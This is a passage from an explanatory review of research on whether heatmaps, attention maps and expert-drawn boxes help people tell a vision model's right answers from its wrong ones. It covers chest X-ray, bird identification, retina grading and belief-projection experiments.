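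The models had often found the text but could not read it. When Zhang and colleagues also gave each model an enlarged crop of the box, accuracy on the smallest text rose from 12% to 56% for BLIP-2, from 56% to 70% for Qwen-VL, and from 66% to 76% for GPT-4o, a commercial model.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found the same pattern in newer models, and in documents, receipts and infographics as well as photographs. The models' deeper layers attended more to the regions that people had marked as evidence than to the rest of the picture, even when the answer was wrong. One model attended to the right part of a picture but answered "nano receiver", probably because the phrase often appears with the brand name "Logitech" in its training text.

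Liu and colleagues then darkened the parts of each picture that received little attention, to make the model's own evidence stand out. For the Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 models, which supplied their own attention maps, the share of exactly right answers rose by 4.6 to 6.5 percentage points. This supports the idea that the models had located evidence they were not fully using. But most of the errors remained. The smaller Qwen model, for example, went from 73% to 78% right.

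A model can also look at the right spot, read it correctly, and still misunderstand what it refers to. *PhysAlign* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with physics diagrams. In one, a cable holds up a rod, and the letter T marks the tension in the cable. The test gives the model the letter's location and asks it to read the letter and name the object it belongs to. If the model reads "T" but assigns it to the rod, a highlight on the letter can't reveal the error. Across ten models, 14% to 60% of correctly read symbols were assigned to the wrong object.

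The ten models included GPT-6 Astra and Gemini-3.8-flash, so the problem affects newer systems too. Overall, Gemini assigned symbols more accurately than Astra (91% against 82%) but earned far less credit for its solutions (21% against 72%). These figures measure whether a model understood a marked symbol, and a highlight of where the model looked might relate to correctness differently.

Different highlights for the same answer can lead a viewer to different judgements. *ConFoThinking* (2026) examined cases in which a model wrote the coordinates of a wrong box and then answered wrongly. Attention still favoured the right region in the middle layers, but drifted towards the wrong one in the late layers, where the model produces the coordinates. A viewer shown the box would have reason to doubt the answer, while a viewer shown a heatmap from the middle layers would have reason to trust it.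 These cases do not show that boxes are the better sign in general, because that also depends on how often right answers come with wrong boxes.

*Do MLLMs Really See It* (Ou, Wan and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that well-placed highlights predict right answers. It found that models that paid more attention to the target object were also more accurate. But the paper compared averages for whole models. A stronger model could attend more closely to the target on every question, whether or not its answer is right, and its highlights would then not help users tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

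Ou and colleagues also reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to the relevant regions in 100 questions. Its accuracy fell from 14% to 10% when they cut that attention to a tenth, and to 3% when they removed it. The sample was small and the starting accuracy very low, but the result suggests that attention to the right region helps a model answer correctly. This is compatible with the findings of Zhang and Liu and their colleagues, because a model may need to attend to the right region to answer correctly and still attend to it for most of its wrong answers.

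### Neat heatmaps and better predictors

People who don't know where a highlight should fall may judge it by its neatness. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether neatness predicts a right answer in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. They measured each attention map's entropy, which is low when a few patches receive most of the attention, and counted the separate clusters besides the main one. Over 3,090 questions, correctness had a correlation of −0.012 with entropy and 0.001 with the number of clusters, both indistinguishable from zero.

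When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma. The models were therefore using information from these patches, but how tightly the patches clustered did not predict whether the models would use it correctly.

This result provides little evidence about placement, because a tight focus counts the same whether it is on the shoulder or the lung. The models were also small, with 3 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and larger ones might behave differently.

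*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which appeared a month later, is not an independent replication. It has the same first author and most of the same co-authors, uses the same 3,090 questions and reports the same two correlations. It also reports that attention was "perfect", meaning tightly focused on the relevant objects, in 15% of wrong answers. To tell whether perfect attention predicts a right answer, we would also need to know the share of right answers that had it. If that share were also 15%, perfect attention would have no predictive value, but if it were 60%, seeing perfect attention would raise the probability that an answer is right from 70% to 90%.

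The May paper also compared attention with other ways of predicting which answers are right, using questions about whether some object was in the picture. It measured each method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Predictor | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
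| Sharpness and fragmentation of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

A hidden-state probe is a small classifier trained to predict, from the numbers inside the model, whether the answer will be right. It needs access to those numbers and a set of questions with known answers. It is also less dependable than its best scores suggest. On a broader set of questions about pictures, PaliGemma's probe scored 0.795, while the probability the model gave its answer scored 0.892. The two papers also report different scores for PaliGemma's probe on a set of 90 open-ended questions, 0.834 in one and 0.738 in the other.

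People can measure agreement among sampled answers without access to the model's internals, so this works with closed commercial models. They ask the same question ten times, with some randomness in the wording of the answers, and count how often the most common answer comes up. This takes ten times as much computation as asking once. When all ten answers agreed, they were right 90.8% of the time.

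## Right and wrong answers with right and wrong explanations

A highlight can help a doctor catch a model's errors only if the doctor reacts differently to good and bad highlights. To test this, researchers need to show people both right and wrong answers, each with good and bad explanations. Kayser and colleagues included all four combinations in their 2024 chest X-ray experiment, which also compared heatmaps with written explanations.

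### How the X-ray experiment worked

The researchers wanted participants who knew enough to disagree with a model but might still need its help. They recruited 85 medical students and doctors, mostly from the UK and Romania, who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Applicants took a short test on three X-rays. Each participant earned a voucher worth about $38 for an hour's work, and the top fifth earned double.

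Each X-ray came with a note about the patient and one suggested finding, such as pneumonia. Participants saw 20 X-rays with each of four displays: no explanation, a heatmap, text, or both. The model was right on about 14 of each 20. Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps from an image classifier, and a language model attached to the same classifier wrote the text. The language model was trained on radiologists' reports to describe the evidence for a finding, such as its location and size. Every X-ray appeared equally often with each display, so no display had easier X-rays than the others.

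The three radiologists' scores measured explanation correctness, meaning how factually true an explanation's content is. If they agreed with the suggestion that the patient had pneumonia, they rated how correctly the heatmap explained it. If they disagreed, they rated how correctly the heatmap marked findings that would be relevant to pneumonia. A heatmap for a wrong answer could therefore score well if it covered a cloudy patch that any doctor would want to check.

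Kayser and colleagues then split the explanations at the median score. The two halves, each with right and wrong suggestions, make four cases:

| Case | Suggestion | Explanation | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | Right | Better half | The model correctly suggests pneumonia, and participants do well, especially with text |
| Revealing | Wrong | Worse half | The model wrongly suggests atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung), and the poor explanations help participants notice the error |
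| Misleading | Wrong | Better half | The model wrongly suggests alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs), and the good explanations lead participants to agree |
| Confusing | Right | Worse half | The model correctly suggests aspiration (inhaled food or fluid), but participants do worse than with no explanation |

A doctor who accepted only the suggestions with good explanations would be right in the convincing and revealing cases, where the answer and explanation are both good or both bad, and wrong in the misleading and confusing cases, where only one of them is good. Real doctors also read the X-ray themselves, but the more they rely on the explanation, the more it helps them in the first two cases and hurts them in the other two.

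### Gains and losses

Across all the X-rays, the four displays led to no significant difference in accuracy. The differences appeared when the researchers separated matched from mismatched cases. In matched cases, the estimated accuracies were:

| Display | Accuracy in matched cases |
|---|---|
| Heatmap and text | 83.6% |
| Heatmap alone | 79.1% |
| No explanation | 77.3% |
| Text alone | 76.5% |

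The paper reports the figure for text and the gaps between displays, and the other three figures follow from these. All four figures are estimates from a statistical model that accounts for differences in participants' skill and X-ray difficulty.

Showing a heatmap with text raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points over no explanation, while a heatmap alone raised it by only 1.8 points. The paper also reports a 4.3-point gain for the heatmap with text in the same cases, but its text does not state what the comparison was. The 6.3-point figure therefore measures the effect of adding both.

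In mismatched cases, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heatmaps alone and by 3.9 points with heatmaps and text, though the second drop was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. These drops are presumably relative to giving no explanation, since the paper uses them to support its claim that people would have been better off without one.

If so, we can roughly estimate how often cases must match for a display to help overall. A heatmap alone gains 1.8 points in matched cases and loses 4.9 in mismatched ones, so it breaks even when about 73% of cases match. With text added, it gains 6.3 and loses 3.9, so it breaks even at about 38%.

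The share of matched cases depends on how well the quality of the explanations distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In the earlier example, where highlights were well placed for 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, 68 of 100 cases match (56 right answers with good highlights and 12 wrong answers with bad ones). On these figures, a heatmap alone would do slight harm, while a heatmap with text would help. The margins of error are wide, so the exact break-even points matter less than the difference between them.

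### Heatmaps compared with text

Participants were worst at rejecting wrong suggestions when they saw text alone. Their accuracy on those suggestions was 6.2 points lower than with heatmaps alone and 7.3 points lower than with text and heatmaps together. When the text was good but the suggestion was wrong, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the model than when they saw no explanation.

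The same readiness to agree helped participants who saw text in confusing cases, where the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor. They were 6.6 points more accurate than those with heatmaps and 5.7 points more than those with both. Overall, participants agreed with the model 67.3% of the time when they saw text and an average of 63.8% with the other displays. Many participants seem to have treated the presence of a written explanation as a reason to agree, with less regard for its content.

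This pattern helps explain why text looked harmless on average. Only 30% of suggestions were wrong, so a loss of 6.2 points on those lowers the average across all the X-rays by 1.9 points. A gain of 2.7 points on the 70% that were right offsets that. The gain and loss may not cancel out for patients, because accepting a false diagnosis and missing a true one can have different consequences.

Kayser and colleagues suggest that assertive or human-like wording may have made people trust the text too much. They did not vary the wording, so the experiment did not test this. Heatmaps differed from text in content as well as form. A sentence can name the size and type of an abnormality, which gives a reader more claims to believe or check.

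At the end, participants ranked the displays from 1 (best) to 4 (worst):

| Display | Average rank | Ranked it first | Ranked it last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 1.85 | 39% | 2% |
| Heatmap and text | 2.05 | 40% | 9% |
| No explanation | 2.98 | 14% | 48% |
| Heatmap alone | 3.11 | 7% | 41% |

On average, participants liked text most and heatmaps least, although they caught more errors with heatmaps. They believed each display came from a different model, and judged the heatmap model to be 17% less accurate than the text model. A hospital that chose a display based on its doctors' preferences might well choose the one that leads them to accept the most wrong suggestions.

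Participants also rated how useful each explanation had been in deciding whether the model was right. When they correctly rejected a wrong suggestion, they found heatmaps more useful the lower the radiologists had scored them, which suggests that some people used bad heatmaps to catch errors. There was no such pattern for text, alone or with a heatmap. The ratings are self-reported, but they fit the finding that participants rejected more wrong suggestions with heatmaps than with text.

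Participants also took longer when they had an explanation, averaging 36.0 seconds per X-ray with none, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. They spent no longer on poor explanations than on good ones, so a strange heatmap does not seem to have made them look at the X-ray for longer.

Newer evidence suggests that the effect of a text explanation depends on how the model writes it. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* summarises a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues on how radiologists use advice from large language models. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses and to more appropriate reliance on the advice. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made radiologists more likely to follow incorrect suggestions. The short explanations in the 2024 experiment came from a much more specialised model, so explanations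 from a current system that presents its reasoning at length may not have the same effect.

### How far to trust the X-ray results

The radiologists rated whether the heatmaps were clinically correct, not whether they were faithful to what the model used, so a heatmap that accurately showed the model using the patient's shoulder would have scored badly. The experiment therefore measured how people respond to the content of explanations, and more faithful heatmaps would not necessarily produce the same benefits. They could even create more confusing cases if they showed that the model had reached right answers from poor evidence.

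The split at the median also makes "good" and "poor" relative. A "good" explanation was only better than the typical one in this set, and two explanations with almost the same score could land in different halves. In an analysis of the full range of scores, higher scores also went with better decisions when the model was right and worse decisions when it was wrong, so the direction of the results does not depend on the split. But a different cut-off would change the sizes of the gains and losses.

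The researchers sorted the model's explanations by quality, rather than showing the same X-ray with a good heatmap and a bad one. X-rays with poor explanations may therefore also have been harder to read, for both the model and the doctors. Comparing each group with similar X-rays shown without an explanation removes much of this problem, but the match was imperfect. X-rays shown without an explanation had no score of their own, so the researchers grouped them by the average score of the explanations that other participants had seen.

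Even the right answers were somewhat uncertain. For each pair of radiologists, agreement on whether a finding was present had a kappa between 0.45 and 0.50, on a scale where 0 means they agreed no more often than by chance and 1 means they always agreed. The researchers calculated these values after dropping X-rays on which one radiologist saw a definite finding and another saw none.

The experiment also can't show how common each case would be in a hospital, because the researchers chose 80 of 160 X-rays partly to get a good spread of high, medium and low explanation scores. Explanations of right suggestions scored much higher than explanations of wrong ones, which would make matched cases more common. However, the radiologists knew whether they agreed with a suggestion when they scored its explanation, and they answered a different question if they disagreed, so some of the gap may come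 from the scoring procedure.

The paper compares many displays in many kinds of case, and with enough comparisons some will look significant by chance. An appendix corrects for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Some effects were no longer significant after the correction, but the benefit of heatmaps with text in matched cases remained. The evidence for the 4.9-point loss from mismatched heatmaps was weaker even before the correction, so the loss is plausible but not established.

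### Bird identification

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) tested all four combinations of right and wrong answers with right and wrong explanations. The 136 participants, who ranged from beginners to experts, each identified 12 birds from photographs, three for each combination. They first named each bird without help, then saw the model's answer with an explanation and answered again.

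Some participants saw a short description, such as "this is a bird with a yellow belly black stripes on its breast", and others saw the three training photographs most similar to the one being identified, according to the model's internal features. No explanation highlighted parts of the image. The researchers counted a description as correct if it agreed with a field guide's account of the species the model had named. They counted the photographs as correct if all three showed that species, and as incorrect if at least two did not. For example, the model correctly identified a Nashville warbler, but the three photographs offered as an explanation showed a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart.

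An explanation counted as correct if it matched the species the model named, so an "incorrect" explanation could point to the right answer. In one case the model mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, but the three similar photographs in its explanation all showed Tennessee warblers. A participant who looked closely at the photographs could have found the correct name. A misplaced heatmap on an X-ray gives no such hint about the right diagnosis.

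Morrison and colleagues asked people for an answer before and after the advice, so they could calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately for correct and incorrect explanations. If relative AI reliance were 70% with correct explanations and 45% with incorrect ones, for example, then of every 20 people who started with the wrong bird and then saw the right answer, five fewer would switch to it when the explanation was incorrect. Relative self-reliance can be compared in the same way to see whether people are more likely to abandon a right answer when the AI's wrong answer comes with a correct explanation.

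Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed this work in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* and reported that incorrect explanations lowered participants' accuracy, particularly among non-experts. This agrees with the loss Kayser and colleagues found in confusing cases and suggests that the problem is not limited to heatmaps or medicine. Experts can probably discount a bad description because they already know what the bird looks like.

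The experiment made errors far more common than they would be in normal use. Half of the model's answers shown to participants were wrong, although the model had misidentified only 14% of the photographs from which the researchers chose. Seeing so many errors may have made participants warier of the advice and led them to examine the explanations more closely than they otherwise would.

In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues again found that incorrect explanations affected both reliance and joint performance. They also reported that people's cognitive styles, their habitual ways of processing information, influenced how they made decisions with different kinds of explanation. But the study also had 136 participants and the same six authors, so it may draw on the same data and shouldn't count as an independent replication.

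Incorrect explanations may also harm people's performance after they stop using the model. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people classified buildings by architectural style with help from a model's written explanations. Incorrect explanations made them less accurate, both while they had the model's help and when they later worked alone. A medical student who learns to read X-rays from a model's explanations could be at similar risk, though the X-ray experiment did not test participants without the model afterwards.

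### Arrows and boxes drawn by radiologists

In some experiments, researchers show physicians expert-drawn highlights and present them as a model's. These highlights don't have the errors that heatmap software makes, so the experiments test how highlights affect physicians when their placement is close to ideal.

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 223 physicians in the United States and Canada eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Half of each physician's X-rays had arrows pointing at the area that supported the diagnosis. A radiologist wrote all of the advice, and all of it was correct, but it was labeled as coming from an AI system for some physicians and from a human radiologist for others.

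Arrows raised the accuracy of the 117 doctors in internal and emergency medicine by 5.7 points. The 106 radiologists gained 3.4 points, which could be due to chance. They had less room to improve, and the arrows also seemed to help them considerably on the hardest X-ray. When the non-radiologists saw arrows and advice labeled as coming from an AI, they were right 87% of the time, almost as often as radiologists who saw unmarked X-rays and advice labeled as coming from a human (88%).

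The result covers only correct advice. Because every diagnosis was right, any physician who agreed with it counted as accurate, so the experiment could not distinguish better judgement from greater willingness to agree. A physician who accepted every diagnosis shown with an arrow would have had a perfect score on those X-rays. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians in their previous experiment, which used the same materials, often failed to dismiss wrong advice, and they expect these participants would have done the same.

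The analysis also had to leave out an X-ray of a healthy patient because there was nothing for an arrow to point at. The 5.7-point gain therefore comes only from X-rays that showed an abnormality, and it doesn't measure how a highlight affects a doctor's ability to recognise that a patient is healthy.

In another experiment, 220 physicians in the United States each read eight X-rays, with right advice on six and wrong advice on two. One group saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the diagnosis, while the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison. Radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation to imitate a strong AI system. Neither group saw advice without an explanation.

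| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with comparison X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes clearly helped when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the difference was small and could be due to chance, but with only two such X-rays per physician, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Physicians diagnosed only about a quarter of these X-rays correctly, whichever explanation they saw.

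Physicians also agreed with the advice faster when they saw boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as physicians relying on the advice without verifying it. A box can also save time by shortening the search for an abnormality, without making physicians less careful, but that explains less well why they agreed faster with wrong diagnoses too.

When the advice was right, physicians who were not radiologists did better with boxes only if the system reported high confidence, while radiologists did better with them only if it reported low confidence. The boxes were also tighter at high confidence, so the effect could come from the reported confidence, how tight the boxes were, or both.

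Like the arrows, these boxes came from radiologists, who would seldom draw one around an obviously irrelevant area. A wrong diagnosis with a sensible box is a misleading case, so physicians saw few or no revealing cases, in which a badly placed highlight could warn them that the diagnosis was wrong. The heatmaps in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues did sometimes provide that warning, because Grad-CAM generated them whether or not they looked reasonable.

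### Degrees of faithfulness

In their own experiment, Baer and colleagues varied the faithfulness of highlights by exact amounts. They used line graphs instead of pictures because people can often classify a picture themselves and ignore a bad explanation. A simulated AI had sorted the graphs into two classes according to a pattern in one stretch of the line. The 200 participants saw graphs with a heatmap that overlapped with that stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on their group. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, they predicted how the AI would classify 20 more.

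People predicted the AI less accurately at 70% overlap than at 100%. Reducing the overlap to 55% made no further difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Less faithful heatmaps reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI at all, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with perfect heatmaps, only some participants did much better than chance, and some of those who predicted well still described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what the AI had used.

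These participants predicted what an AI would answer and did not judge whether the answer was true, so the result does not directly show whether highlights would make diagnoses better or worse. It does suggest that a highlight's effect on people may not change linearly with its quality. A developer could make real technical progress by improving a heatmap's overlap from 55% to 70% without helping users understand the model any better.

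## What people conclude from a highlight

A doctor who sees a heatmap over an infected lung may conclude that the model's answer is probably right because it looked in the right place. If the heatmap covers the shoulder instead, the doctor may conclude that the answer is probably wrong. Both conclusions are justified only if the highlight's location helps predict whether the answer is right, so researchers need to find out whether it does and whether people draw these conclusions.

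### From the right place to the right answer

Ray, Cogswell and colleagues studied the first conclusion with a visual question answering model in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021). People saw a photograph, a question about it and an attention map, and judged whether the model would answer correctly. A comparison group saw only the photograph and the question. Everyone earned a bonus that grew with their accuracy.

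The researchers measured placement against existing records of where people had looked to answer the same questions. They divided each picture into a 7-by-7 grid, ranked the 49 cells by the model's attention to each, and compared that ranking with the human one. A correlation of 0 would mean the two rankings were unrelated.

Participants expected a right answer more often when the model's attention resembled human attention. This did not help them, because the average correlation between the model's attention and human attention was almost the same when the model was right (0.32) as when it was wrong (0.31). For example, when asked what kind of truck was in a photograph of a dump truck, the model attended to the truck but answered "pickup".

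| Display | Correct predictions overall | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 57.2% | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Ordinary attention map | 56.9% | 63.2% | 49.6% |
| Selected attention map and error map | 60.0% | 59.5% | 60.4% |
| Human-like attention map and error map | 60.1% | 65.2% | 55.1% |

The ordinary map made almost no difference. Ray and colleagues mention several earlier works that also found little or no benefit from attention maps, including *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018).

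The last two rows of the table include a new kind of highlight, the "error map." The researchers trained a second network to predict when the model would fail, then used Grad-CAM to highlight the regions that led it to predict a failure. An error map covering the truck meant that the model might misjudge the truck even though it was attending to it. With the selected attention map, people foresaw 11 percentage points more of the model's failures than with the ordinary map alone, but they also foresaw fewer of its successes. The paper's abstract calls the overall benefit a 30% improvement, but accuracy rose only from about 57% to 60%. The second network's predictions were about 70% accurate, so showing people those predictions might have helped them more.

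The "human-like" maps came from a network trained to imitate where people look. Their correlation with human attention rose to 0.57 for right answers and 0.54 for wrong ones. The maps were more plausible than the ordinary ones in both cases, so a viewer could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones by where the highlights fell.

Ray and colleagues also tried placing the same blob in the centre of every picture. It scored fairly well on their measure of how helpful a map could be, because the model tended to be right when the relevant object was in the middle. So a highlight can give some indication of whether the model is right without being faithful to how the model reached its answer.

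### When people can see the answer

People in that experiment had to predict, without seeing the model's answer, whether it would be right. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested a more common situation, in which people see the model's label and decide whether to accept it. They showed about half of their 320 online participants photographs from ImageNet, a large collection that includes many everyday objects. The others saw photographs of dogs, which the model had sorted by breed. The model was ResNet-34, a smaller version of the ResNet-50 described earlier.

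All participants saw the label, the model's confidence, a short definition and some sample pictures of the class. Four of the five groups also saw an explanation. One group saw heatmaps of the classifier made with Grad-CAM, and another saw heatmaps made with Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that most raise the score for the label. A third group saw heatmaps from a separate network that marks the main object in a picture without using the classifier. The fourth saw the three most similar training pictures from the class the model had chosen.

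A third of the labels were right, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third were mistakes the researchers had caused by slightly changing the pictures.

| Explanation shown with the confidence score | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Main-object heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
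| Three similar pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM was no more useful than a heatmap unrelated to the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues observed that heatmaps often marked the main object whether or not the label was right. In one example, the model labeled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. A heatmap over the bird did not help people tell the two species apart, but pictures of real lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bird lacked.

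With dogs, the heatmaps usually covered a broad part of the body, not the specific features that distinguish breeds. People who saw heatmaps from Extremal Perturbation were significantly less accurate than those who saw no explanation. On the dog pictures the researchers changed, explanations tended to make people accept more of the model's wrong labels. Showing people similar pictures did not solve this problem either, because those pictures often showed a breed that looked nearly identical.

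Heatmaps did better when the researchers left out the changed pictures and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in the full collection. On ImageNet, software that accepted every model label above a fixed confidence and rejected the rest would reach 80.8% accuracy. People who saw the confidence score reached 84.8%, and those who also saw heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. But on dogs, people did worse than the software with or without heatmaps. Heatmaps may therefore help people who already know what they are looking at, although the main-object heatmap also contributed to the gain on ImageNet.

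The researchers then checked whether well-placed heatmaps led to better decisions. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation between overlap with the object (IoU) and people's accuracy was 0.22, so overlap accounted for about 5% of the variation. In the other three combinations of heatmap and dataset, the correlations between placement scores and accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.07. Good placement therefore seems to have done little to help people accept right answers. Because the analysis covered only correctly labeled pictures, it doesn't show whether bad placement helped people reject wrong answers.

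Knowing how heatmaps work may not solve the problem. In a small follow-up with researchers in machine learning and computer vision, five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.0% accuracy and six who saw similar pictures averaged 76.7%. With so few people, the size of the gap is very uncertain.

In *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues (2022) also found that people tended to trust answers that came with explanations, even when the answers were wrong. The explanations for right and wrong answers did not differ enough for people to tell which answers were right. The experiments had nearly 1,000 participants and tested Grad-CAM and three models that build explanations into their decisions, two of which compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures.

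Highlights can also both help and mislead expert users. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Sayres et al., 2019), ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. They detected 79.4% of moderate or worse cases unaided, 87.5% when they saw the model's grades, and 88.7% when they also saw heatmaps. Grades with heatmaps made them more accurate for patients who had retinopathy but less accurate for patients who did not. One possible reason for the lower accuracy is that heatmaps can also mark parts of a healthy retina, which doctors may mistake for damage if they take warm colours as a sign of disease.

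### A box around the suspected cancer

A pilot experiment by Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, gives some evidence that people don't treat a highlight as proof. If they did, a box around a harmless spot should make them more likely to see disease there. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The researchers later excluded one radiologist who had doubted the cover story.

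The first session had no AI. In the other three, the researchers invented the results of a supposed AI system, which labeled each X-ray "normal" or "abnormal". They made 12 of the 90 results wrong, with four missed cancers and eight false alarms. In the last session, a box also marked the suspicious region whenever the system reported "abnormal". The table shows how often radiologists made the same mistakes as the system on those 12 X-rays.

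| Session | Missed cancers (four X-rays) | False alarms (eight X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI without boxes | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists raised slightly fewer false alarms with boxes than without, though the difference could easily be due to chance. In another session without boxes, the radiologists believed that the AI's result would not be kept in the patient's file, and false alarms were also 80.5%. The uncertainty is wide enough that boxes could still increase false alarms in other settings. Even without a box, though, radiologists often followed the AI's wrong "abnormal" result.

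The drop in missed cancers, from 33.0% to 20.7%, was statistically significant. The system had called these four X-rays normal, so they had no boxes, and the radiologists can't have improved by judging where the boxes were. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the X-rays without boxes. Familiarity may also have helped, because the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time. With five radiologists and four X-rays, the whole difference is two or three readings out of 20.

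Boxes also helped radiologists find more cancers when the system was right, just as correct arrows and boxes helped physicians in the experiments described earlier. But even with boxes, the radiologists missed far more of the four cancers than they had without AI.

### From the wrong place to the wrong answer

Even without a highlight, someone who recognises a barn in a photograph tends to assume that the model will recognise it too. Psychologists call this belief projection. It makes the model's errors hard to foresee, especially on pictures that people find easy. A misplaced highlight could correct this assumption by showing that the model used part of the picture that a person would have ignored.

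In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), Yang, Vong and colleagues tested this with 631 people recruited online. In each of 150 trials, a participant saw a photograph and two categories, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and guessed which one a "robot" would choose. The robot was a version of ResNet-50, which had chosen correctly on 50 of the photographs and wrongly on 100. Participants received no feedback.

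Bayesian Teaching is a method for choosing explanations by predicting what a learner will conclude from them. The researchers used a second model as a stand-in for the learner and, for each photograph, looked for training pictures from the two categories that would lead this model to give the same answer as the robot. The method can also treat individual pixels as examples. To produce a heatmap, it hides random parts of a picture many times and gives more weight to pixels that were visible when the classifier favoured the chosen label.

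The 15 conditions differed in whether people saw heatmaps, example pictures and category names. The table compares the group that saw no explanations to a group that saw heatmaps and well-chosen examples. The first row describes an imaginary person who always recognises the object and assumes that the robot does too.

| Group | Successes foreseen | Errors foreseen | Correct predictions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
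| Complete belief projection | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| No explanation | 85% | 33% | 50% |
| Heatmaps and examples | 79% | 44% | 55% |

Without explanations, people predicted most of the robot's successes but only a third of its errors. When the categories were familiar, they were better at predicting successes and worse at predicting errors. This is consistent with belief projection, in which people expect the robot to find easy whatever they find easy themselves.

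The researchers estimated the effect of heatmaps separately by comparing all the groups that saw them with all the groups that did not. Heatmaps multiplied the odds of foreseeing an error by about 1.5 and the odds of foreseeing a success by about 0.6. In the group with no explanation, effects of this size would raise the share of errors foreseen from 33% to about 43% and lower the share of successes foreseen from 85% to about 77%. In the barn photograph, for instance, the heatmap gave the barn less weight than the weathervane, a hint that the robot would answer "flagpole".

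Heatmaps therefore made people expect errors more often, sometimes wrongly. The full explanation raised the sum of the two shares in the table from 118 to 123, so people became only slightly better at telling successes from errors, and most of the change was a general increase in doubt.

This doubt improved overall accuracy because two-thirds of the robot's answers were wrong. If the robot had been right 70% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have predicted about 69% of its answers correctly without explanations and 68% with them. On these figures, the explanations help only if the model is right less than about 64% of the time, and most models people would want to use are more accurate than that.

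Another reason for caution is that the software computed each heatmap for the label the robot had chosen, so participants could sometimes guess the label from what the heatmap covered. This helps people predict an answer they can't see, but a doctor who can already see the model's answer, "pneumonia", learns nothing new from such a hint and still has to judge whether the answer is true.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) made the prediction task harder in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* by leaving the heatmap off the picture participants had to judge. The 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether a classifier would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they studied 12 similar pictures that included some of the classifier's successes, misses and false alarms. Half of the participants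 also saw heatmaps of these examples.

Participants who saw heatmaps predicted the classifier's results correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not. Across both groups, participants correctly predicted 79.4% of the classifier's successes, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. They predicted success in 67.3% of cases, although the classifier succeeded on only 42.9% of the photographs. This again looks like belief projection. However, Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design does not support firm conclusions about each kind of outcome, because they did not fully balance the order of the photographs and included none in which the classifier correctly found no cat or horse.

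The heatmaps influenced what people thought the classifier used. When people saw heatmaps, 84% of the features they listed were parts of the animal or things close to it, such as legs, ears or a saddle, compared with 55% when they did not. People with heatmaps less often mentioned general properties such as colour or background, which may also affect a classifier but are hard to mark as a region. Heatmaps were least informative when the classifier had missed the animal, because they usually highlighted very little and couldn't show which feature the classifier had failed to find.

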